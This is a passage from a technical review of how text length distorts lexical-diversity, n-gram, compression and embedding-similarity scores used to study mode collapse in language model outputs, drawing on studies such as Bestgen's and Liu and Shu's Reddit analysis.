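The first text changes subject halfway through. Only 4 of the 28 possible pairs of words in the whole text match, but 2 of 6 match within each half, so the halves have a lower HD-D. The second text repeats its opening at the end, so cutting it in half leaves no repetitions within either half, and HD-D goes up. Both texts have the same length and word frequencies, so the difference comes entirely from where the repetitions fall.

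Ordinary prose is probably more like the first text, because writers tend to use the words for a subject close together. If so, HD-D should usually be higher for a whole text than for its pieces, as Treffers-Daller and Kyle and colleagues found. Even an index with no built-in dependence on length would rise in this way for texts that move from one subject to another.

This test is easier for local indices to pass. For MATTR with a 50-word window, cutting a 240-word essay in half removes only the 49 windows that cross the cut, out of 191. Cutting still disturbs their scores when the pieces are very short. Four pieces of 60 words leave just 44 windows, so the score depends on a small and uneven part of the essay.

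Bestgen also re-examines other evidence against HD-D. In 2007 McCarthy and Jarvis computed HD-D for the first 50 words of 141 texts, then for increasingly long openings up to 200 words. The average dipped slightly and then climbed steadily, which they attributed to length. Bestgen repeated the analysis on 188 learner essays and got the same average curve, but scores rose in some essays and fell in others. A flaw in the formula would not push scores in opposite directions, so more likely some writers varied their vocabulary more as they went on and others less.

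In studies from 2013 and 2015, Fergadiotis and colleagues used different methods to evaluate HD-D and judged it unfavorably. Their methods, factor analysis and related techniques, estimate whether several indices reflect one underlying quantity. Bestgen considers this evidence indirect because the result depends on which indices the researcher includes.

### Thinning a text instead of cutting it

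Bestgen compares parallel sampling with three methods that shorten a text by removing words throughout:

- Random sampling shuffles all the words and scores the first 60, 80 or 120 of them, then averages over 10,000 shuffles. Tweedie and Baayen had already used this method.
- Ordered random sampling draws the same random words but puts them back in their original order, so the result reads like a text with gaps.
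- Alternating token sampling divides the text into groups of two, three or four consecutive words and sends one word from each group, chosen at random, to each sample.

With groups of two, the third method could split "the dog and the cat saw the dog" into "dog and saw the" and "the the cat dog". Bestgen prefers this method because it keeps the words in order and spreads every sample evenly over the text.

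Thinning favors HD-D over local indices. Deleting words at random leaves any text's average HD-D unchanged, as the previous section explained, and Bestgen acknowledges that shuffling can only confirm the stability of such an index. The other two methods also delete words more or less at random, so HD-D was almost certain to pass them too. Thinning is a harder test for local indices because, when half the words are deleted, a 50-word window spans about 100 words of the original and includes repetitions it would otherwise have missed.

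Cutting favours indices that work on short passages, and thinning favours indices that ignore word order. This explains much of the disagreement over HD-D. Thinning tests whether an index's formula reacts to the number of words alone, and HD-D's does not. Cutting tests whether continuous passages of different lengths get the same score, and HD-D often scores the longer ones higher, probably because they cover more subjects.

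Both results are correct, but the second is closer to a real comparison of language models. A 300-word answer and a 3,000-word answer are both continuous passages, and neither is made by removing words from the other. If the longer answer has a higher HD-D, its vocabulary is more varied overall, but perhaps only because the model had room to cover more subjects.

### Why equal averages prove little

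Researchers usually run these tests by scoring every text at each length, then using analysis of variance (ANOVA) to check whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain. If the differences are not significant, they conclude that length has no effect.

Bestgen finds two faults in this reasoning. Significance tests can give evidence for a difference, but failing to find one is not evidence that none exists, because the data may simply be noisy. Averages can also stay level while individual texts change a great deal, as long as some go up and others go down. His results for MATTR on the 188 essays show both problems:

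| Method | 60 words | 80 words | 120 words | 240 words | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 0.7740 | 0.7744 | 0.7750 | 0.7753 | 0.67 |
| Random sampling | 0.7803 | 0.7803 | 0.7802 | 0.7802 | 0.03 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, MATTR passes with parallel sampling and fails with random sampling. But the scores of individual essays were more stable with random sampling. Each essay kept almost exactly the same score at every length, so the ANOVA could detect an average drop of 0.0001. With parallel sampling, many essays' scores moved enough to change their ranking, and some essays ranked below another at 60 words and well above it at 120.

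He replaces ANOVA with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts. If *T* is the variance between texts, *L* the variance between lengths, and *E* the remaining variance, including texts that react differently to length, then

ICC = *T* / (*T* + *L* + *E*).

An index that gives each text the same score at every length has an ICC of 1. Bestgen cites a rule of thumb from psychological testing that, when important decisions depend on a score, 0.90 is the minimum and 0.95 is desirable.

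An ICC applies only to texts about as varied as those in the test. If the standard deviation of the true scores were half as large and the errors stayed the same, *T* would shrink to a quarter of its value and an ICC of 0.95 would drop to 0.83. Texts from a single model may well resemble one another more than essays by different learners do, so an index that ranks the essays reliably could be much less reliable for the model's outputs.

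### Results for ten indices

Bestgen used two collections of argumentative essays by learners of English. One had 188 essays of 240 to 400 words by writers from ten Asian countries or regions, and the other had 223 essays of 485 to 890 words by French, German and Spanish speakers. He shortened the essays to 240 words in the first collection and 400 in the second, then compared those texts with samples a half, a third and a quarter as long. He tested each index eight times, using four methods on each collection.

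The ICC of HD-D was at least 0.9993 in six of the eight tests, all but the two that used parallel sampling. The ICCs of MATTR, MTLD and MSTTR almost always exceeded 0.90, as did that of an index that averages over a few randomly placed 50-word passages. MATTR did slightly better than MTLD, which did relatively badly on shuffled texts. A third collection, of learners describing a scene from Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid*, led to the same conclusions.

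The type-token ratio and its transformations (Guiraud's *R*, Herdan's *C* and Maas's *a*) did very poorly, and so did the index that samples words with replacement. Bestgen advises against all five and singles out Guiraud's *R*, which is still common in research on language learning. For *R* and the type-token ratio, this verdict is the firmest in the literature, because they fail both when texts are cut and when they are thinned. Maas's index looks better in the interviews that Kyle and colleagues analysed, where its correlation with length was near zero. But that means only that there was little overall trend, and an index that rises and then falls can still give the wrong score at most lengths. Bestgen's samples also included lengths of 60 and 80 words, at which the index was unstable in the interviews too.

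### Rankings depend on the sample size

Indices that reduce every text to a common length avoid the first problem, but someone has to choose that length: the sample size for HD-D, the window for MATTR, and the threshold ratio that ends a segment for MTLD. Bestgen found that this choice changes how the texts rank. Some essays scored as more diverse than others at a small setting and less diverse at a large one. A change in the average score alone would not matter, since it affects all texts.

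He tried ten settings for each index, with samples or windows of up to 240 words for the shorter essays and 400 for the longer ones. For MTLD he used thresholds from 0.66 to 0.75, a range recommended by McCarthy and Jarvis that probably made the index look better than it should. This time he computed the ICC without the variance between settings, so only changes in the relative positions of the texts counted against an index. The best values barely exceeded 0.90. HD-D was the least affected overall, but it fell well short of its near-perfect results for text length.

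The previous section showed that sample size determines how much rare words count, and window length determines which repetitions count. Bestgen therefore expects any index of this kind to have the same problem.

In practice the consequences may be modest. For the shorter essays, he correlated diversity with the marks that professional editors had given:

| Words in sample or window | HD-D | MATTR |
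|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.285 | 0.390 |
| 120 | 0.333 | 0.368 |
| 240 | 0.341 | 0.341 |

Neither MATTR nor HD-D had a statistically significant difference between its highest and lowest correlations, although MATTR looks clearly better than HD-D at 24 words and ties with it at 240. Across the five adjustable indices and both collections, only two such differences were significant, one of them for MTLD in the shorter essays.

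Bestgen suggests computing HD-D at several sample sizes and checking that the conclusion holds at each. If rare words matter as much as common ones, the sample should be as large as the shortest text allows, while a sample of 42 words makes results comparable with earlier studies. Researchers could also choose the setting that best predicts an outside score, as Kyle and colleagues did when they tried every MATTR window from 1 to 100 words and chose 11. This is reasonable for predicting proficiency but riskier for measuring diversity, because the best predictor may succeed for another reason, such as reflecting how fluently a person speaks. For a comparison of language models, the safest procedure would be to fix a few sizes in advance and report whether the models rank in the same order at every size.

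### Agreement with human judges

An index can be stable without measuring what readers would call diversity, so a few researchers have compared scores with people's ratings. Kyle and colleagues report that Jarvis did this in 2017 with 60 written retellings of a story, and found that ratings of diversity correlated at 0.669 with HD-D and 0.577 with MATTR. Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis later studied 315 essays by native speakers and 300 by learners in *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (2021). They found correlations of 0.602 for HD-D, 0.505 for MTLD and 0.492 for MATTR, so even HD-D scores accounted for only about 36% of the variation in ratings.

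HD-D did better than MATTR both times. Perhaps readers notice repetitions that are too far apart for MATTR's 50-word window to capture. Bestgen proposes using human ratings to test whether the distance between repetitions matters, a question he says has received almost no attention.

The best predictor of the ratings in the 2021 study was abundance, roughly the number of different words in a text, which is not corrected for length. Abundance and variety (what the corrected indices measure) together explained 74% of the variation in ratings, and whether the writer was a native speaker made almost no difference. Longer essays contain more different words, so raters probably scored them higher for a difference that length-corrected indices are designed to remove. A high correlation with human ratings can therefore be a sign that an index still depends on length.

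Proficiency scores have the same drawback. Kyle and colleagues cite a study of spoken tasks in which Guiraud's *R* correlated at 0.701 with speaking ability, ahead of HD-D at 0.615 and MTLD at 0.535. *R* rises with text length, and better speakers usually say more.

Treffers-Daller doubts that judges can rate diversity separately. She argues that the concept is hard to grasp and that judges may be rating the overall quality of a text. She instead compared the indices with a general test of French, which correlated at 0.79 with HD-D and 0.57 with MTLD. *Validating lexical measures using human scores of lexical proficiency* (2013), a chapter in the same volume, used human judgments of free-writing samples.

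Jarvis argued in 2013 that lexical diversity has several dimensions, including the variety of word forms and how close the words are in meaning. Every index discussed so far treats "glad" as no closer to "happy" than to "bridge". This is a serious limitation for studying mode collapse, where the worry is often that a model expresses one idea in many different words.

### How short a text can be

In 2021 Zenker and Kyle looked for the shortest texts that still give a usable score. Kyle and colleagues report that the pair cut 4,542 learner essays into pieces of 50 to 200 words and compared nine indices. MATTR was the most stable across that range, so 50 words may be enough for it. Koizumi and In'nami had earlier studied 38 speakers and found no index completely independent of length, but MTLD was stable in texts of at least 100 words.

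In the interviews that Kyle and colleagues studied, HD-D was stable only in pieces of at least 190 words whose lengths differed by no more than 65 words. All these minimums come from parallel sampling, so the one for HD-D probably depends as much on how speakers change subject as on the index. Bestgen notes that attempts to restrict particular indices to particular text lengths have not been reliable.

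A 30-word chat reply is too short for a 42-word sample or a 50-word window. A study whose data contain such replies has to use a smaller sample or window for every text, or leave the short replies out. Leaving them out could bias a comparison if one model writes more of them than another.

### From 400 words to 20,000

None of these tests used texts as long as a long model output. Bestgen's longest essay had 890 words, but he shortened it to 400 before testing the effect of length. Kyle and colleagues also stopped at 400 words, and Treffers-Daller at 420. She cites earlier work that found MTLD stable from 100 to 2,000 words, but 2,000 words is a tenth of a 20,000-word story.

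Some conclusions still hold at any length because they follow from arithmetic, such as the stability of HD-D under random deletion. Two known weaknesses also shrink as texts get longer. MATTR with a 50-word window gives less weight to the first 49 and last 49 words, which together make up 41% of a 240-word essay but 0.5% of a 20,000-word story. If MTLD is about 80, its estimate for an unfinished segment matters a lot in the essay, which has only three segments, but much less in the story, which has about 250.

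The tests do not show how the scores behave in a 20,000-word text. Average HD-D was already drifting within the first 200 words of the learner essays. A long story can also contain kinds of repetition that rarely occur in an essay.

Suppose a model writes a 2,000-word chapter in which two randomly drawn words match 1% of the time, then repeats it nine times. In the resulting 20,000 words, the chance of a match rises only to 1.04%, and HD-D with 42-word samples falls by less than 0.01. MATTR changes only because of windows that span two copies, and MTLD should hardly change either. The plain type-token ratio would fall by nine tenths, and in this case the fall would reflect real repetition. HD-D with 2,000-word samples would also reveal the copying, but Bestgen did not use samples of more than 400 words. A good score at the usual settings therefore does not rule out massive repetition in a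 long output.

Bestgen recommends a further test in which people write complete texts of different lengths on the same topic. He concedes that learners might find the length requirement unnatural. The experiment is easier with language models, since a researcher can request the same story many times at 500, 5,000 and 20,000 words and compute the ICC across the three lengths. The researcher would still have to check how much new material the longer versions contain, because a story that adds new events should also add vocabulary.

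## Why do word-sequence and compression scores mislead on outputs of unequal length?

The indices in the last two sections score one text at a time, so ten copies of the same rich story would all score well. Studies of language models more often use scores that count repeated word sequences across a set of outputs. These scores can detect copying from one output to another, but most also change when the outputs get longer.

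### Four scores and how length affects them

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, so "time is a river" contains three 2-grams: "time is", "is a" and "a river". Shaib and colleagues (2024) review the main repetition scores in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Four kinds recur throughout the literature:

- Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-grams divided by the total number of *n*-grams. Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio under another name.
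- Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's 1-grams to 4-grams also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU takes a model's other outputs as the references and averages the results.
- Self-repetition takes each 4-gram in an output and counts how many other outputs contain it. The score is the logarithm of the sum of these counts plus one, averaged over all outputs.
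- The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined into one file, divided by the file's size after compression with gzip, a program that replaces repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy.

Suppose a model answers a request for a metaphor with "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is a river" again. No answer repeats a word, so distinct-1 is 1.00 for each answer alone, but it is 5/12, or 0.42, for the three together. The two river answers have a BLEU of 1 with each other. Each has a BLEU of 0 with the thief answer, because BLEU multiplies the shares of matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams, and these answers have no 4-gram in common. Averaged over the three pairs, Self-BLEU is 0.33. Self-repetition is log 2 for each river answer and 0 for the thief answer, which averages 0.46.

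| Score | Kind of diversity | When outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-*n*, each output alone | Within-output | Falls (looks less diverse) |
| Distinct-*n*, outputs pooled | Both | Falls (looks less diverse) |
| Self-BLEU | Across-output | Changes little, or rises slightly |
| Self-repetition | Across-output | Rises (looks less diverse) |
| Compression ratio, outputs pooled | Both | Rises (looks less diverse) |

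Distinct-*n* falls as outputs get longer, for the same reason as TTR. Self-repetition adds up matches without dividing by length, so an output with twice as many matching 4-grams scores about 0.69 higher. The compression ratio rises because gzip has more earlier text to refer back to in a longer output. BLEU divides by the length of the text, which partly protects Self-BLEU, but longer references still contain more *n*-grams to match. Adding outputs affects pooled distinct-*n* and self-repetition in much the same way as lengthening them, so a fair comparison also needs the same number of outputs from each model.

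The compression ratio can also miss repetition across long outputs, because gzip searches for repeats only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 words of English. When outputs are 100 words long, that range covers about the previous fifty. But if a model writes the same 20,000-word story ten times, the previous copy of each sentence is out of range, so the ratio for all ten stories is almost the same as for one.

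### Which scores duplicate each other

Shaib and colleagues computed these scores and several others for news summaries by six models. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the *n*-gram scores, so many of them are redundant once it is reported. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the other scores, and Self-BLEU correlated only weakly. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, along with a compression ratio for part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), which detects repeated sentence patterns.

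Some of the agreement between scores may come from length. Average text length ranged from 52 to 452 words across sources, and two scores that both depend on length will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length, but its scores were below 0.05 for every source, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

To control for length, Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article. The effect on four of the sources was as follows:

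| Source | Mean words before cutting | Compression ratio, full | Compression ratio, cut | Self-repetition, full | Self-repetition, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (human) | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 6.22 | 2.76 |
| Reference summaries (human) | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 3.91 | 2.76 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 4.94 | 2.88 |

At full length, the journalists' articles had a higher compression ratio than the summaries of five of the six models, which made the journalists seem more repetitive than those models. After truncation, the articles had a lower ratio than the summaries of all six models, and the large differences in self-repetition almost disappeared.

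The scores are more trustworthy when lengths match. Shaib and colleagues also scored stories that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The three sets averaged 375, 372 and 370 words, and the set that people wrote alone was the most varied on every score.

Cutting outputs to the same length is common, and *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) does this before computing TTR and distinct-*n*. Shaib and colleagues call it crude and impractical for leaderboards, because a new model with shorter outputs would require recomputing the old scores, which is impossible if the old outputs are no longer available. Cutting also discards 99% of a 20,000-word output if another model writes only 200 words.

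### Dividing by an expected count

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, keep the whole text and change what distinct-*n* divides by. Their expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) compares the number of distinct *n*-grams with the number that random drawing would produce:

EAD = distinct / (*V* × (1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*)).

Here *C* is the total number of *n*-grams in the outputs and *V* is the number of *possible* *n*-grams, not the number of types in the text as in earlier sections. If all *V* are equally likely, the probability that a particular *n*-gram does not appear is (*V* − 1)/*V* for one draw and ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C* for *C* draws. Subtracting the second probability from 1 gives the chance that it appears at least once, and multiplying that by *V* gives the expected number of distinct *n*-grams.

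Real words are far from equally likely. "The" accounts for roughly one in twenty words of English, but with the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues suggest, the formula gives it a probability of one in 30,522. Real text therefore starts repeating words much earlier than the formula predicts. For the earlier answer with 70 types in its first 100 words and 400 in all 1,000, the formula predicts 99.8 and 984 types. EAD falls from 0.70 to 0.41 and plain TTR falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so the correction has almost no effect at these lengths. It has even less effect for 2-grams, because there are about 930 million possible word pairs and the expected count is practically equal to *C*.

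In very large samples, the score rises with length instead. The expected count can never exceed *V*, so once *C* is much larger than *V*, the score is close to the number of distinct words divided by a constant. Between these extremes, EAD is fairly flat. If the number of distinct words grows as *C*^0.6, EAD reaches its lowest point at about 29,000 words and varies by only about a tenth between 15,000 and 60,000, while distinct-1 drops by 43%. This may partly explain why EAD looked stable on film subtitles when Liu and colleagues tested sets of 2,000 sentences, which contain tens of thousands of words. EAD still declined with length on Twitter posts, and they suggest this is because the platform's length limit leads people to pack more into fewer words. They advise checking how EAD behaves on a model's training data before using it.

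They also compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. EAD had the higher correlation on two datasets, 0.70 against 0.67 and 0.60 against 0.56, but these differences are small for only ten systems. The replies averaged 8 to 11 words, so the comparison is little evidence about long texts. The raters were told that adding new words is harder in longer sentences, so their ratings already partly included EAD's correction for length.

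### Building a target length into the score

Another approach gives the score a preferred length. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, propose a penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) for a text of *L* words and a target of *T* words:

PATTR = types / (*L* + |*L* − *T*|).

If the text is shorter than the target, the denominator is always *T*, so the score is the number of types divided by a constant and rises as the text gets longer. If the text is longer than the target, the denominator is 2*L* − *T*, which grows by two for every added word, so the score falls faster than TTR would.

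The choice of target therefore determines which lengths score well. In a large set of video scripts by seven models, the rank correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, +0.03 with 275 and +0.91 with 400. The correlation can be near zero even when the score depends on length, because the score rises over some lengths and falls over others. *A Penalty Goes a Long Way* uses PATTR to select varied training examples close to a required length, and the score suits that purpose. In a comparison of two models, it would mix vocabulary with how closely each model kept to the target.

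### Ranking among texts of the same length

*Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) compares each text with others of about the same length instead of using a formula. It first does this in training. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B, wrote short stories and then redrafted them under instructions to avoid repetition. A pair of drafts entered the training data only if the redraft scored higher for both diversity and quality and their lengths differed by at most five words. Each model was then trained on 3,000 such pairs to prefer the redrafts. Without the length rule, an earlier method, DivPO, selected preferred stories that were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. With the rule, the average difference was about one word.

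The length-matched training increased diversity on most tests. In 100 invented personas, the share of different home cities rose from 33% to 42% for Llama but fell from 31% to 27% for Olmo, whose share of different occupations rose from 52% to 61%. These figures measure diversity across outputs, whereas the main score for stories was the average distance between the embeddings of the words within a story. That score rose from 0.852 to 0.858 for Llama. It tends to increase with length, and the tuned models wrote longer stories even though their training pairs were matched in length, so longer stories could explain part of the rise.

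*Diverse, not Short* therefore adds a diversity decile score. Deshpande and colleagues grouped 800,000 stories by word count and calculated the thresholds that divide the diversity scores at each length into ten equal groups. A new 120-word story gets a rank from 0 to 9 among stories of that length. On this measure, the matched training raised Olmo-2-7B's score for every vocabulary index except Maas's. Four annotators also compared pairs of stories. They picked the matched method's story as more diverse in 50% to 72% of comparisons with the original model and 52% to 73% of those with DivPO. Two of the four had worked on the study, and the pairs were the least similar available.

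The decile is probably the easiest correction in this section to extend, because it works with any score and requires no assumptions about how vocabulary grows. But it needs a suitable reference collection. Ranks based on five-sentence stories from two models would not apply to essays, and hardly anyone will have thousands of stories of exactly 20,000 words, so researchers would have to group long outputs into wide length bands. To study mode collapse, they would also have to rank whole *sets* of outputs against other sets with similar lengths.

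### Fixing length in advance

Researchers can also equalise lengths before scoring, most simply by requesting a length in the prompt. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* that detailed personas added very little diversity compared with stating a length cutoff. If an experiment changes the persona and the length instruction together, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of the cutoff for an effect of the persona.

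Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, controlled length during training. Their reinforcement learning rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names, but tended to make stories shorter. The original model's stories averaged 481 words. They tried three versions of a length penalty, which gave averages of 366, 410 and 484 words, and adopted the third. They preferred this to correcting the scores afterwards because a language model labelled each story's genre and tone, and nobody can reliably adjust such labels for length. Matching averages controls length only weakly, since a model that wrote half its stories at 100 words and half at 860 would also average 480.

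Solati Dehkordi and Lampos acknowledge the objection to all such controls that varied length can itself be a form of diversity. Ten stories that range from a 100-word fable to a 3,000-word courtroom drama offer a reader more choice than ten stories of 500 words each. A fixed length can also change the content, because one model has to pad its fable and another to drop a subplot. The results then describe how the models behave when given a length instruction, which may differ from what ordinary users see.

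The objection is a good reason to report the spread of lengths separately, but not to let length affect a score of vocabulary or content. A researcher can let models write at their natural lengths and then compare outputs within the same length band. If one model never exceeds 300 words and the other never writes fewer than 1,000, their lengths do not overlap, and comparing them requires new outputs written to a requested length.

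### Do models have a poorer vocabulary than people?

Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and found near-universal agreement that AI text has less lexical diversity than human text, with only two studies reporting the opposite. But Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found higher diversity in the models' texts on all six of their measures. They gave one essay question to 240 people, and gave it thirty times to each of four versions of ChatGPT. The people's essays averaged 273 words and the models' averaged 466.

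| Writer | Words | Types | Types / words | Types per 50-word window (MATTR) | Close repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The types here are dictionary forms. The fourth column is the ratio of the group averages. The last column is Kendro and colleagues' measure of dispersion, which counts repetitions of a word within 20 words, so lower values mean more diversity.

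The raw number of distinct words (types) depends heavily on length. GPT-4 used 56 more types than GPT-4.5, but its essays were 193 words longer, and GPT-4.5 was clearly more varied by MATTR and dispersion. TTR errs in the other direction. It rates GPT-3.5 as slightly less varied than people, although GPT-3.5 had more types in an average 50-word window and about half as many close repetitions.

The choice of models also explains part of the disagreement. Of the 44 studies in the survey, 25 used GPT-3.5. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* found the highest MATTR in its two newest models, and *Beware of Words* (2024) found GPT-4 more diverse than GPT-3.5 in most cases at the same settings. Only nine of the surveyed studies used more than one prompt, so many of their results may depend on how a single prompt was worded.

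A study could also find model text less or more diverse than human text just by changing the sampling settings. Temperature, for example, controls how often a model picks less likely words. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), MTLD and Simpson's index were fairly close to human values at a temperature of 1.0, but showed less diversity than in human text between 0.5 and 0.7 and far more above 1.0. A mild penalty on repeated words raised MTLD to more than four times the human average.

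Both verdicts can also be true if each model essay has a rich vocabulary but all the essays draw on the same words. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) offers some evidence of this. Its models wrote 243 words per response against 78.5 for people, but their responses scored as less diverse on Self-BLEU, and new words appeared much faster in the pooled human text. Length could affect both results. Longer responses can raise Self-BLEU, and for the same total number of words, the human text contains about three times as many separate responses, each of which may introduce a new subject. A fairer test would use equal numbers of responses to the same prompts, at similar lengths.

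### Different words or different content

Besides correcting for length, a diversity score needs to fall when content narrows. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested whether scores do this. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either varied or much the same content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases.

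In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of five replies ranges from "Pretty much everything" to asking why the person cares. In the other set, all five replies say in different words that nothing much happened. Distinct-1 is 0.88 for the first set and 0.80 for the second, a small gap for a large difference in content. Across 200 sets, distinct-*n* failed to separate high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones, but human ratings separated them clearly.

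The same *n*-gram scores did well in a second test, where Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead of the content. They conclude that temperature and similar settings mostly change a text's form rather than its meaning. A developer who raised the temperature to fix mode collapse could therefore see distinct-*n* improve while the outputs still contained the same few ideas.

Human ratings are a better standard, but they also have limits. In pilot experiments, people rated varied sets as low in diversity when the quality was poor, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality separately first. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten replies, even though each reply was short, and fifty long stories would be much harder to judge. Scores from neural networks trained to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing detected differences in content better than *n*-gram scores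 did, but people were still substantially better.

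## Why do embedding similarity scores mislead on long texts?

Many studies of mode collapse compare embeddings of whole texts because word-based scores miss ideas that recur in new wording. A neural network called an encoder produces these embeddings. They reflect meaning, but many encoders also place long texts closer together than short ones, whatever the texts are about. A model that starts writing longer answers can therefore appear to have collapsed even though its ideas are as varied as before.

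### What the mean pairwise cosine measures

The standard score is the mean pairwise cosine, which is the average cosine similarity over every pair of *n* sampled outputs. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) applies it to 50 answers from one model and to pairs of answers from two models. The paper adds a check that needs no encoder, based on how many four-character sequences two answers share.

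Suppose the researcher scales every embedding to a length of 1, which does not affect the cosines. The cosine of two vectors is then their inner product. Adding up the inner products of every vector with every vector gives the squared length of their sum, *s*. This total includes *n* comparisons of a vector with itself, each worth 1, and leaving them out gives the score:

*H* = (|*s*|² − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

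The average vector is *s*/*n*, so *H* is nearly the squared length of the average vector. If the average vector of 50 outputs has length 0.9, its squared length is 0.81 and *H* is 0.806.

When vectors are averaged, parts that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while any component that all the vectors share remains. *H* is therefore high whenever the outputs have something in common, even if it isn't an idea. They may share only a topic, a register, or a component that the encoder gives to almost every text.

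### A toy model of the effect of length

A toy model, which does not describe any particular encoder, shows how length alone can raise the score. Suppose a text consists of *k* segments and its embedding is the average of their vectors. Each segment's vector is the sum of two parts. One part, *c*, is the same for every segment of every text and has a squared length of 1. The other is specific to the segment, points in an independent random direction and has an average squared length of 4.

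Averaging leaves *c* unchanged, but the specific parts partly cancel, so their squared length shrinks to 4/*k*. Two unrelated texts have only *c* in common. Their inner product is 1, the squared length of each is 1 + 4/*k*, and their cosine is

1 / (1 + 4/*k*).

| Segments in each text (*k*) | Cosine of two unrelated texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 |

The 16-segment texts share no more content with each other than the one-segment texts do. Yet their similarity score reaches 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* used as its main sign of convergence. If a base model wrote one-segment answers and its post-trained version wrote 16-segment answers, the score would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without any mode collapse.

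### What length did to a study of Reddit

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found an effect of this kind in an earlier study by Liu. That study followed two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. The similarity of conservatives' comments had been falling, but after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 it was 0.0081 above its earlier trend. Liberals' comments changed much less. It looked as if AI had made conservative discourse more uniform.

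Changes in comment length could also explain the apparent rise in similarity. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. If shorter texts score as less similar, the score would fall while comments shrank and level off when they stopped. A trend line fitted to the earlier years continues downward, so level scores would look like a rise compared with it.

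Liu and Shu tested this explanation on the same 6.06 million comments, mostly using a sample of 915,225. They used the original study's encoder, DeBERTa, a general language model not trained to compare texts. They also used two encoders trained for sentence similarity, BGE and mpnet.

One test took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and kept only the first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words of each. Between 10 and 150 words, *H* rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, an increase eight times as large as the reported break. It also rose with BGE, from 0.452 to 0.612, so training an encoder for sentence similarity does not guarantee protection against the effect of length. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Cutting a comment also removes some of its content, so the test does not isolate length perfectly. But the longer versions contain more detail that should set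 the comments apart, and two of the three encoders still gave them higher similarity scores.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test, replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from both forums and all seven years. This preserved the comment lengths in each month but removed everything else that might make that month's comments similar. With the real comments, the shift among conservatives exceeded the shift among liberals by 0.0089. With the replacements, the difference averaged 0.0072 over fifty repetitions, or 81% of the original.

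Short comments may also differ from long ones in content, for instance if more of them are jokes. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation using 8,000 comments of at least 200 words. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 of these and cut them to the lengths of that month's real comments, so the mix of topics and authors was the same on average in every simulated month. Length alone still reproduced 78% of the difference with DeBERTa and 96% with BGE. With mpnet, the simulated and real differences were almost equal, at 0.0032 and 0.0031, but both were small.

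In DeBERTa and BGE embeddings, the direction that dominates the average vector also tracks comment length, whereas mpnet encodes length in weaker directions that contribute little to *H*. Content can also change DeBERTa's similarity scores less, because two random comments already have a cosine of 0.924, compared with 0.520 for BGE and 0.111 for mpnet.

The same problem appeared on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers. After November 2022, the DeBERTa score jumped by 1.62 standard deviations on Super User and 1.63 on Unix & Linux, both technical sites, but the placebo jumped by even more, 1.90 and 2.09. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, whereas on Reddit the false signal came from comments that shrank and then stopped shrinking.

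Even the direction of the length bias depends on the encoder and the texts. On Stack Exchange, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell under mpnet up to about 40 words, and hardly changed under BGE, although length had strongly affected BGE scores on Reddit. A single correction formula therefore could not work for all three encoders.

### How centering can reverse a real difference

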